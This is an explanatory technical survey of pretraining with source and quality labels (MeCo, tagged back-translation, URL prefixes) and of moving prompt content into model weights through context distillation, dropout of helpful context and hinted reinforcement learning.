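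The researchers also added the tag to test sentences in the systems with plenty of data. This lowered scores by 2.0 to 11.1 points on original text but raised them on six of eight sets of translated text. So the tag had come to mean "this input is a translation".

Later tests of tagged back-translation were mostly favourable. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), which proposes a rival method, found tagging 1.88 points better than ordinary back-translation from English to German. From Vietnamese to English, tagging was 0.3 points better than an ordinary system that used one saved version of the model, but 0.23 points worse than one that used an average of several. *The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) reports a gain of 1.9 points from adding tagged back-translation to a competition system, but the developers had also selected the synthetic text to suit the task, so the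 tag's share of the gain is unknown.

Tagged back-translation probably works because the model sees plain input throughout training and learns how to translate it from the human-made pairs. The toxicity model of Korbak and colleagues could learn how to handle plain input from only 1% of its training sentences.

### Tags for harm and quality in recent pretraining

More recently, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to larger language models by inserting a harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe pretraining text. When the model is in use, the prompt contains no tag, but the software checks at each step how likely the model is to produce the tag next, and favours continuations that make it unlikely. The model's own predictions thus serve to detect harmful text. This is not really unprefixed use, since the method depends on the model's knowledge of the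 tag at every step.

Maini and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. But they also filtered the data, rewrote harmful pages to explain the dangers, and added examples of refusals and moral education, so the tag can explain only part of the drop.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares results with and without quality labels. The researchers used a language model to grade documents on style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of each graded document. Another version used a written critique of one or two sentences instead of the label. They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the maths and code documents. With a label in the prompt, the model averaged 48.7 over a set of benchmarks,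 against 43.1 for ordinary training, and scored 50.2 on GSM8K school maths problems, against 35.8. The ordinary model was tested with the same choice of labels in its prompt, or none, so the advantage must come from training with the labels.

Cui and colleagues tested the model without a label in a second experiment. They started from a model with 95 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining and continued training it on labelled maths or code. With the label, this model reached the same scores as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute. Without the label, its scores stayed close to those of the ordinary model. The researchers take this as confirmation that the label in the prompt causes the improvement.

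The model scores lower without the label than with it, but almost as well as a model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents. So whatever maths and code an ordinary model would have learned from those documents carried over to unlabelled use, but the extra benefit of the labels did not. The formula at the start of this section predicts this result. The model imitates its best documents when given a label for high quality, and without a label it imitates the whole mixture, as an ordinary model does.

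Training first on 95 billion tokens of plain text may have helped by getting the model used to unlabelled input before labels were added. Gao and colleagues' model, which had no such stage, performed worse than an ordinarily trained model when used without web addresses.

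## Pretraining with source labels and finishing without them

Cui and colleagues' quality labels helped only when the prompt included them. Gao and colleagues wanted an improvement that would last without the labels, so they ended pretraining with a *cooldown*, a final stretch of training on plain documents. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

### How MeCo works

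For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts "URL:" and the source website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document, followed by a blank line. The loss covers only the document. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on different documents with nothing in front of them. The cooldown continues the same training run, and the learning rate keeps falling on its original schedule, starting the cooldown at about an eighth of its peak. MeCo adds almost no overhead, because collections of web text usually record where each page came from.

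In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They tested it on ten sets of questions about knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt and no labels. The model averaged 56.7 with MeCo and 55.7 with ordinary pretraining. Ordinary pretraining needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used 33% less data for the same score.

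One point is a small difference to support such a large saving, and Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind. But scores from partway through training also favour MeCo. With 128 billion tokens, including a cooldown, it scored 56.1, already above the ordinary model's final score. That would be a saving of at least 20%. MeCo was also ahead on two other collections of web text, by 0.8 and 1.1 points, and at three other model sizes, by 0.2 points for the smallest and 0.6 for the two largest.

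### Four mixtures of labelled and plain text

To test whether the cooldown was necessary, Gao and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the same 160 billion tokens. The table gives scores without labels for all ten tasks together and for two that consist of school science questions.

| Training text | Ten-task average | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | 55.7 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
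| All labelled | 50.3 | 28.8 | 42.6 |
| 90% labelled and 10% plain, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 43.1 | 50.0 |
| 90% labelled, then 10% plain (MeCo) | 56.7 | 44.1 | 51.2 |

The model trained without any plain text lost 5.4 points on average, but the drop varied widely by task. Its score fell 13.9 points on ARC-Challenge, almost to the level of guessing, and 27.6 points on CommonsenseQA. On the other eight tasks the average drop was only 1.6 points, and on one of them the model improved. It isn't clear why the drops on those two tasks were so large. On most tasks, the model seems to have kept most of what it learned even without a cooldown.

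Most of what the MeCo model could do without labels must have come from labelled documents, and the plain text in the cooldown made it available. The cooldown can't have taught the missing skills from scratch, because it lasted for 16 billion tokens and the ordinary model scored only 48.7 after its first 16 billion.

Mixing the plain text in throughout worked nearly as well as saving it for the end, and the 0.3-point difference may be noise. Gao and colleagues estimated the noise by finishing one ordinary run with three different sets of documents, and the average scores varied by only about 0.1 points. But those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs could differ by more.

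The length of the cooldown didn't matter much either. Cooldowns of 10% and 20% gave 56.7 and 56.8, while 30% gave 56.2, presumably because a longer cooldown leaves less training with labels.

The MeCo model could still use labels after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each task, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and put it before the prompt. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's barely changed. If 57.2 is the score with the prefix, the performance gap is less than 1%.

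### Scrambled addresses work as well as real ones

Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string. All Wikipedia pages still shared a label, but it no longer suggested an encyclopedia. The average score was again 56.7. Short topic descriptions written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6. Using only the last part of the domain, such as "org", gave 56.2. Naming only the most common 0.2% of sites and marking all others "unknown" gave 56.4.

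The scrambled labels show that a label helps as long as it marks which documents belong together, whatever the words in the address mean. The model therefore can't have benefited from associating the word "wikipedia" with reliable text. What carries over to unprefixed use must be something it learned about the documents themselves from having them grouped.

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The model might identify which groups are useful and learn more from those, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did with its marked biographies. Or the labels might help it organise what it learns, regardless of the groups' quality. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

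### Short prompts in an artificial language

Gao and colleagues' main results all come from prompts with five worked examples, which give the model many clues about the kind of text it is reading. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested what happens with fewer clues. They used an artificial language so they would know exactly what each label revealed.

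Their sentences come from a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. For example, a rule might replace A with B C, or with B C B. Each sentence starts as a single symbol and goes through five rounds of replacement. Each round replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished sentence has between 32 and 243 symbols.

Each round has two alternative sets of rules, and a coin toss decides which set applies to the whole sentence. Five coin tosses give 32 possible grammars. The labels are the results of the tosses, and Higuchi and colleagues trained models that saw none of them, the first one, the first three or all five.

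Only half of the training sentences had labels. The other half had blank tokens in the same five positions, and so did all the test sentences. The models had therefore been trained extensively on the same kind of input as in the test.

The researchers gave each model the first few tokens of a sentence and had it complete the sentence. A parser then checked whether the rules could have produced the whole sentence. The parser accepted rules from either set at any point, so a sentence could pass without the model identifying which of the 32 grammars applied. The table gives the proportion of grammatical sentences.

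| Labels in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| First | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| First three | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a five-token prompt, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time and the model trained with all five labels never did. By 25 tokens, their success rates were nearly equal. Having plain sentences in half of the training data didn't prevent the failure on short prompts.

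Higuchi and colleagues conclude that labels help when the prompt is long. The table supports this for models that saw one or three labels, which scored about three to six points higher than the model with no labels when prompts were 25 and 50 tokens long. The model with all five labels was never clearly ahead of the model with none.

They also tested whether the models could work out the missing labels, by training linear classifiers to predict the labels from a model's internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but clearly beat chance on the model trained with none. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of the difference was gone. So a model that had seen the labels in training was worse at recognising them from the text alone. A linear classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form,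 but the result matches the pattern in the table.

### Averaging over the possible labels

To explain these results, Higuchi and colleagues describe prediction as a weighted average. Let x be the text so far, y the continuation and G the grammar. A model that doesn't know the grammar has to consider all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, G) × p(G | x), summed over the grammars G

The last factor is the probability that the model gives to each grammar after reading x. If j is a possible set of labels, this factor is itself an average:

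p(G | x) = Σ p(G | x, j) × p(j | x), summed over the labels j

Labels make p(G | x, j) easier to learn because they leave fewer grammars to choose from, 16 with one label and four with three. When the model is used without a prefix, it also needs p(j | x), the probability of each label given the text, and it gets no practice at this from sentences that come with their labels.

This explains why partial labels did best on long prompts. With all five labels, only one grammar is possible, so the model gets no practice on those sentences at telling grammars apart. With one or three labels, it still has to choose among the remaining grammars. A long prompt makes p(j | x) easy to estimate however the model was trained, and the model can then benefit from having learned the other factor well.

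In a made-up example, a model answers a history question correctly 90% of the time when it continues an encyclopedia and 40% of the time when it continues a forum. If the prompt leads it to give the two sources equal probability, its accuracy is 65%. If a longer prompt raises the encyclopedia's probability to 95%, accuracy rises to 87.5%. A model that recognises sources poorly stays near 65% until the clues become very strong.

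*Steerable by Design* (2026) applies the same averaging formula to every new token and points out a security problem. Since the model infers the source from the text, anyone who writes part of the text can influence that inference, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue like a Reddit user. A label that the user can't change removes the averaging, but it must stay in place when the model is used.

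One of Higuchi and colleagues' results doesn't fit their account well. They measured the loss without labels at five positions in the sentence, and the four models never differed by more than 0.0005 nats. They suggest that the labels' good and bad effects cancel out, but the effects would have to cancel almost perfectly at every position.

The equal losses are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 0.00. If a model samples from its own probabilities and fewer than 1% of its completions are grammatical, it assigns all the grammatical completions together a probability below 0.01. That adds at least 4.6 nats to the loss per sentence. Over a typical sentence of about a hundred tokens, this is roughly 0.05 nats per token, a hundred times the largest difference measured.

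So the complete failure at five tokens probably depends on how the test worked. The models may have always written the most likely next token instead of sampling. The result of 0.20 for a one-token prompt suggests this, since its reported spread of 0.40 is exactly what one complete success and four complete failures would give. Or the prompts may have combined rules in ways no training sentence did, since the researchers say they drew them from a grammar that allows both sets of rules at once. Labels may still make a model worse at recognising what it is reading, as the classifier results suggest, but the size of the drop is not a reliable guide to what would happen in ordinary language models.

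### Short and long prompts on real web text

The same pattern appears on web pages, in a much milder form. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For one model, 90% of the training text had its full web address in front and the other 10% had an empty label, with the two kinds mixed throughout. They tested the models on nine tasks, again with an empty label in front.

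| Training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web addresses, mixed with 10% unlabelled | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

With five worked examples, the model trained on addresses was 1.1 points ahead, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. Without examples, it had almost no advantage. The averaging theory predicts this difference if the examples help the model recognise the kind of text. But performance didn't collapse on short prompts, probably because even a single question in English gives much more evidence of its likely source than five symbols of an artificial language do.

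Another experiment by Gao and colleagues fits the theory. They tested their MeCo model without worked examples, once with no label and once with the address of a trivia site, www.factmonster.com. The label raised the score on CommonsenseQA from 54.7 to 60.9, compared with 63.8 for five worked examples and no label. On OpenBookQA, the label raised it from 48.4 to 52.4, slightly above the 51.2 with five examples. So a label can provide some of the benefit of a longer prompt. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because worked examples also show the model what form the answer should take, and they helped no more than the label on two of the four tasks.

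In the last row of the table, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi repeated MeCo and found no improvement. They mention their different data, model and testing software as possible reasons. The learning rate also differed. Gao and colleagues' peak rate for the 1.6-billion-parameter model was ten times higher, so their rate during the cooldown was about the same as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's peak rate. A cooldown at a very low rate might not adapt the model enough to plain text. But Gao and colleagues' largest model had a peak rate only slightly above that of the failed replication, and it still gained 0.6 points.

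The addresses helped in both projects, as long as the training included some plain or unlabelled text and the test had worked examples. The evidence for putting the plain text at the end is much weaker. It is mainly the 0.3-point difference in Gao and colleagues' comparison, and the replication is evidence against putting it there. Neither project tested whether a cooldown removes the failure on short prompts in the artificial language.

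### Finer labels, and labels at the end

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found no benefit from labels for quality or topic. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) traced this to how coarse the labels were. They kept the same model size and data, again left 10% of the labels empty, and tried two versions of each label.

The coarse quality label was a whole number from 3 to 5, while the fine one ranged from about 25 to 50. The coarse topic label was one of 576 combinations of subject and format, while the fine one was a free-form description of the document written by a language model. The table gives average scores on the nine tasks. Ordinary training scored 46.7.

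| Label in front | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Full web address | – | 47.7 |

Models trained with addresses or fine quality scores reached the ordinary model's final performance after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Models trained with fine topic labels took 80 billion. Each improved result is an average over three runs, which makes this better evidence than most in the field, although the ordinary model's result seems to come from a single run. Using addresses and fine quality scores together gave no lasting advantage.

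The test prompts for these scores still began with the two tokens that normally surround a label, with nothing between them. The models had seen this empty pair in a tenth of their training, so it signaled that a label was missing. An ordinary user's prompt wouldn't have those tokens, so the scores don't show how the models would do with no prefix at all.

Finer labels helped here, but in the grammar experiments the most detailed labels did worst. The prompts may explain the difference. The ordinary model's scores match those from five worked examples in the earlier project, so the prompts in these tests were probably long enough for the model to recognize the kind of text. It's also likely that the full set of labels in the artificial language specifies the grammar completely, while even a detailed web label leaves the model much to learn about a document.

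The two projects' results also differ on how labels affect a model's internal representations. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a document's topic, quality or author from activations after at most 100 tokens, with an empty label in front. The classifiers did worst on the model trained without labels. In the grammar experiments, the model trained without labels did best at short lengths and about equally well at longer ones. So on real text, labels seem to have made the model better at recognising the kind of document, at least once it had read a paragraph or so.

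A control experiment complicates the idea that labels work by grouping documents. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five new tokens in front of 90% of the text. The tokens carried no information about any document, but the average score still rose to 47.1, almost half of the improvement from addresses. The model learned to attend to them differently depending on the quality of the text. Adding an empty label everywhere gave no benefit, so the researchers think the model used the extra tokens to store information about quality that it had inferred itself.

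They also tried putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it. Every document then starts as plain text, and the tests had no added tokens, so no prefix is missing at test time. Fine topic labels again gave 47.3, and coarse quality labels gave 47.1. This saved 20% of the tokens instead of 40%. In the averaging formula, a label at the end directly trains p(j | x), the part that a label at the start leaves out. The researchers didn't separately test whether this helps on short prompts.

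### Labels that stay useful

Some questions, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", can't be answered correctly without knowing the country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 42 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent in front of the text. They then asked the models 1,700 such questions, once with each of two countries' labels, and measured how often a model's preference between the answers switched correctly.

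| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both columns are from tests with labels in the prompt. Without labels, the two prompts are identical, so the model can't switch. Training with labels added only two or three points, so most of the ability to use a label came from ordinary training. This is perhaps not surprising, since the labels contain country names.

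Mukherjee and colleagues also tested models trained on news from a single continent, with and without labels in training and with and without labels in use. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, was lowest with labels at both stages. Labels at only one stage gave intermediate perplexity, and labels in use seemed to help more than labels in training.

By this measure, a model trained only on labelled articles did slightly better on plain articles than a model trained on plain ones. The 5.4-point drop in Gao and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this, but it was a drop in task scores, which can diverge from perplexity. Their MeCo model had slightly worse perplexity than the ordinary model (13.3 against 13.2) but scored higher on the tasks. News articles are also all of one kind, so a missing label leaves less to infer than it would on the whole web.

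### Step 3.5 Flash

All these experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters. The largest model known to have been trained with this kind of label is StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). It has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. StepFun pretrained it on about 17.6 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as in Gao and colleagues' main experiment. Each example began with a readable label giving its content type, language, subject area and source.

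For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun computed the loss on both the label and the text, so the model also learned to write labels. After that, StepFun kept the labels in front of the text but computed the loss only on the text. Its reasoning is that the model had by then learned to use the labels, so training could focus entirely on predicting the text.

StepFun doesn't mention a cooldown without labels in its account of pretraining. The finished model still works well on ordinary prompts, and its maths and programming scores are close to those of the leading models of early 2026. Later training may have had the same effect as a cooldown, since StepFun fine-tuned the model on 7.2 billion tokens of prompts and responses, presumably without labels, and then used reinforcement learning. But StepFun doesn't compare the model with one trained without labels, so its scores don't show whether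 the labels helped, or how much of any benefit remained without them.

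## Moving what a prompt provides into the weights

Developers who pretrain with source labels have to include unlabeled text as well so that the model also works without the labels. *Context distillation* doesn't need this step because it trains a student without the prompt to match a teacher that has it. Another approach trains the model with the helpful text in its context and gradually removes it.

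### A teacher with the prompt and a student without it

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation as a way to turn a plain language model into an assistant. A prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, already made the models more helpful and less toxic. But it filled much of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once, and added computation to every answer.

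They therefore trained a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were there. Let C be the prompt, X a text from a large corpus, p₀ the original model and p_θ the copy. The loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over the possible next tokens v

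It is zero only when P and Q are the same. Here the teacher is the original model and the student is the copy. The loss depends on p_θ(X), which also determines how the student behaves without a prompt, so there is no mismatch between training and use.

Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have a different effect from distillation. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this prompt predicts 64 next, and distillation trains the student to predict 64 without the prompt. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text.

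Distillation reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did. People preferred the prompted model's answers to the distilled model's about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation loses something.

### Instructions, examples and working

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to other kinds of context. The teacher's prompt could include detailed instructions and worked examples, and the teacher could write out its reasoning before answering. The student had a shorter prompt, or only the input, and learned to give the final answer directly.

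To measure what the student keeps, let B be the score without the prompt before training, T the teacher's score with the prompt, and S the student's score without the prompt. The share of the prompted score is S/T. The share of the prompt's benefit is (S − B)/(T − B). Like the share of the gain, it adjusts for the starting score.

On ten language tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions. It kept 80% of the prompted score and 75% of the gain from instructions.

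The student kept more when the context was examples. On a task that turns English questions into database queries, the teacher scored 28.2% with eight examples in its prompt. Distillation raised the student's score without the examples from 0.3% to 27.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight examples reached 18.9%, perhaps because distillation lets the student practise on many new questions that the teacher has answered.

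Snell and colleagues also used distillation to train a small model to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Its accuracy at this rose from 0% to 95%, compared with 93% for the teacher, which wrote them out. This is better evidence of a new skill than most results on reasoning models, because the model could previously do such sums only step by step.

Snell and colleagues also tested which features of the input the student had learned to respond to. The teacher had instructions for one of four classification tasks, while the student had only a number that stood for the task. When each number always came with its own kind of text, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the task from the text. When they mixed the kinds of text across the numbers, the scores were 70% and 16%, so the student had learned to use the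 number.

### The same answers with and without the prompt

Shin, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Prompt Internalization*, tested directly whether leaving the prompt out of training matters. They used long prompts that told Llama-3-8B-Instruct how to act as an agent, for example by running commands on a computer. The model first produced conversations for 1,000 simulated requests with the prompt in place. They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers, with the prompt in front of all, half or none of them, and tested it without the prompt.

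| Model | Prompt in test | Computer commands | Web browsing | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Yes | 17.4 | 17 | 54.2 |
| Trained with prompt always present | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with prompt half the time | No | 13.2 | 12 | 31.1 |
| Trained without prompt | No | 16.0 | 12 | 35.6 |

The small-loss principle explains the zeros. The same model generated the answers with the same prompt, so if they are random samples, the gradient is zero on average at the start of training. The half-and-half version learned from the examples without the prompt and kept 57–76% of the prompted score.

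The differences between the last two rows are small, given that the browsing test has only 100 tasks and the commands test has 144. Training a model to work without the prompt can also fail. A version that trained all the weights to match the teacher's probabilities scored 0 on every task, which Shin and colleagues attribute to having only 1,000 examples.

Their own method also trains the student to write out the prompt and explain why its answer should change, so the loss covers the prompt's contents directly as well as their effect on the answers. This raised the student's score to 100% of the prompted score for computer commands and 82% for the two web tasks.

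### Learning from the student's own outputs

In these experiments, the student trained on text from a corpus or from the teacher. When the student is used, however, it has to continue its own text, and one early mistake can lead to a situation its training didn't cover. Ye and colleagues addressed this in February 2026 with *on-policy* context distillation, in which the student writes the training text.

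The student writes an answer y to the input x without the prompt c. The teacher then reads c, x and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. The loss is the average over positions t of

KL( p_student(· | x, y before t) ‖ p_teacher(· | c, x, y before t) )

The student now comes first, so this is the *reverse* KL divergence. The forward version heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to something the teacher might write, whereas the reverse mainly penalises it for writing outputs to which the teacher gives low probability. If the teacher gives two answers 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%, the forward divergence is 1.61 nats and the reverse is 0.64. The reverse loss therefore lets a student that can't copy everything concentrate on some of the teacher's good answers.

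Ye and colleagues distilled two kinds of prompt. For maths problems and two puzzle games, the prompt was a list of lessons that a model had written after earlier attempts. For answering medical questions and detecting harmful content, it was a system prompt optimised for the task. The table gives accuracy for five of the nine combinations of task and model.

| Task and model | Before, no prompt | Before, with prompt | Student, no prompt | Share of prompted score |
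|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 102% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 | 122% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 | 111% |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 106% |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 | 120% |

The student beat the prompted model in all nine cases. It had practised on training problems that the original model never saw, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this gave it an extra source of learning. The student could therefore score above 100% without having all of the prompt's content in its weights, because practice could make up for what it lost.

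The older kind of distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's outputs, also beat the prompted model in all nine cases. The student scored higher in eight of the nine when it learned from its own outputs instead, usually by one to four points.

Keeping the teacher fixed also helped. When the teacher changed along with the student, accuracy on Sokoban was 18.8% instead of 53.9%, and some runs broke down partway through. This is probably because the student's errors carry over into its own training signal.

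To see what the student forgot, Ye and colleagues tested the maths and game models on IFEval, an instruction-following test. On-policy distillation lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.9 for distillation on the teacher's outputs. They also distilled a prompt about harmful content and then tested the students on medical questions. The on-policy student did about as well as before, roughly four points above the other student. Training on the student's own text probably causes less forgetting because that text is already close to what the model would write. Snell and colleagues had dealt with forgetting by mixing about 65,000 older examples into 10,000 new ones.

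### Putting the prompt back

Since distillation doesn't train the student with the prompt, restoring the prompt can lower performance. *When Context Returns* tested on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of task and model. In eight of them, accuracy fell when the prompt was restored, and the student often missed questions it had answered correctly without the prompt. In some of the others, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it.

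Training the student against the teacher both with and without the prompt worked poorly as a remedy, with a severe early drop in prompted accuracy. If the teacher has several good answers, the student may learn one with the prompt and another without it.

Matching the student to itself worked better. The researchers added a loss term that pulls the student's prompted probabilities toward its unprompted ones, which are held fixed. The prompt then turned correct answers into wrong ones less often in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the rate fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14.

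### Distilling a document in under a second

A developer could also distil a document, so that the model can answer questions about it later without rereading it. But each new document needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. *Doc-to-LoRA*, from February 2026, instead trains a second network that reads a document and produces a LoRA add-on for the language model in less than a second. It trains this network on about 3.2 million texts with the usual distillation loss.

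The table shows results for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on three sets of questions about long documents. Each figure is the model's score as a share of its score with the document in the prompt.

| Questions | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on 25 generated questions | Distillation on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48% | 53% | 104% |
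| QASPER | 53% | 48% | 95% |

The middle method took about seven minutes per document. *Doc-to-LoRA* did similarly well or better in a tiny fraction of that time, but both methods lost about half of the score on two of the three tests. The method in the last column isn't realistic because developers don't know the questions in advance. Its results show that a small add-on can hold one answer, but they don't show whether it can hold a whole document.

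On SQuAD, which has short passages, *Doc-to-LoRA* kept 82.5% of the score, but the model could have earned some of that without the passage. Its answers contained 18.5% of the correct words with no passage, 74.0% with the add-on, and 88.6% with the passage in the prompt. By this measure, the add-on kept 79% of the passage's benefit.

The add-on can also interfere with the model's existing knowledge. The researchers replaced the SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the same questions. The model scored 0.201 with that sentence in its prompt and 0.096 with an add-on made from it. Ordinary distillation of the sentence did not lower the score, which was 0.211. The network that produces the add-ons had trained only on questions about the document it was given, and the researchers suspect that its add-ons make the model answer every question as if it were about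 that document. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

### Removing the helpful text a little at a time

The other approach keeps the helpful text in the prompt of the model being trained. Zhu and colleagues studied it in March 2025 with the artificial translation task mentioned earlier. The task turns one string of characters into another in five steps, each with its own phrasebook. Each step moves the first character to the end, splits the string into pairs, and looks up each pair in the phrasebook. Because of the shift, the pairs overlap from one step to the next, so each character of the answer depends on ten characters of the input. The model can't write down the intermediate strings, only filler tokens that give it more computation.

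Zhu and colleagues first taught Llama 3.2-3B to use phrasebooks in its prompt, with a new random set for each example so that it couldn't memorise any. They then fixed one set of phrasebooks and compared five ways of learning it:

- *No context:* only inputs and answers.
- *Fixed dropout:* the rules needed for each input, with a random 20% of them removed.
- *Annealed dropout:* the needed rules and some unneeded ones, with the share removed rising from 0 to 100% over the first 60% of training and staying there.
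- *No dropout:* all the needed rules, every time.
- *Wrong context:* the same as annealed dropout, but with incorrect rules.

All the models were tested without phrasebooks. The model trained with annealed dropout learned fastest, followed by the one with fixed dropout, and both needed about a tenth as many examples as a model trained without context. The model trained with no dropout did about as well as random guessing, as did the models with incorrect rules and a model that had skipped the preparation.

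The failure without dropout resembles the zeros in Shin and colleagues' table, because the prepared model could already translate with a full set of rules.

The success of fixed dropout is more surprising. With enough examples, that model translated perfectly without any phrasebook rules, although it had always had about 80% of them in training. Translating one string takes 50 to 100 look-ups, so the model would almost never have seen an example with every rule it needed missing. It must have learned the rules separately and combined them when none were provided.

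As noted earlier, the model stores a rule only if removing it raises the loss. This finding comes from a test with a prompt that included some rules no training example needed. After annealed dropout, the model translated well with the rules that training examples had needed, but did no better than chance on strings that required the others.

The model could use the rules but not state them. When the researchers gave it the left side of a rule from the last phrasebook, it completed the right side less than 1% of the time, about as often as guessing would. For the other four phrasebooks, it almost never succeeded.

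### Why partial help makes learning easier

Zhu and colleagues also proved that context can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Without phrasebooks, learning from inputs and answers takes at least n^Ω(d) examples, where n is the number of characters in each alphabet and d is the number of translation steps. The exponent Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d. This lower bound applies to methods that learn from averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does.

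With phrasebooks that lose rules one at a time, a search procedure needs only on the order of n⁶ d log d, because an error in the answer identifies the missing rule when all the others are present. The procedure tries the n² possible replacements, stores the one that works and moves on to the next rule. The amounts needed for the d steps therefore add up instead of multiplying.

This second result rests on strong assumptions. In the simplified model it concerns, each layer performs one translation step and stores its rules in a separate matrix. The model must already know how to use a phrasebook, and the training must remove rules in a suitable order. The proof for gradient descent instead of search covers only two translation steps, and the general case is a conjecture. The experiments with Llama always used five steps, so the tenfold saving doesn't show whether the advantage grows exponentially.

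In the simplified model, gradients pointed to the right rule less often as more rules went missing at once. Gradual removal may have done best because it avoids removing so little that the model learns nothing, or so much that it faces the original hard problem. *SkillCore* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that applies the same idea to agents by gradually removing written descriptions of skills from the prompt.

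### Reinforcement learning with hints

Hints are especially useful in reinforcement learning when problems are hard. A common method samples several answers to a problem and gives each one an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A hint in the prompt can help the model produce some correct answers, but the model later has to answer without it.

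Hints range from vague pointers to complete solutions. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three levels of hints, none of which reveals the final answer. The lowest level only points to the key concept. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) can put between 20% and 100% of a reference solution in the prompt. When the prompt contains the full solution, the model only has to verify it.

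In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the start of a correct solution and rewarded it for finishing the problem. The model had produced these solutions itself by trying each problem until it succeeded. The researchers chose openings that reached a key idea, because accuracy stayed near zero with shorter openings and jumped once the idea was included. They left the opening out of the loss, so the model trained only on the continuation.

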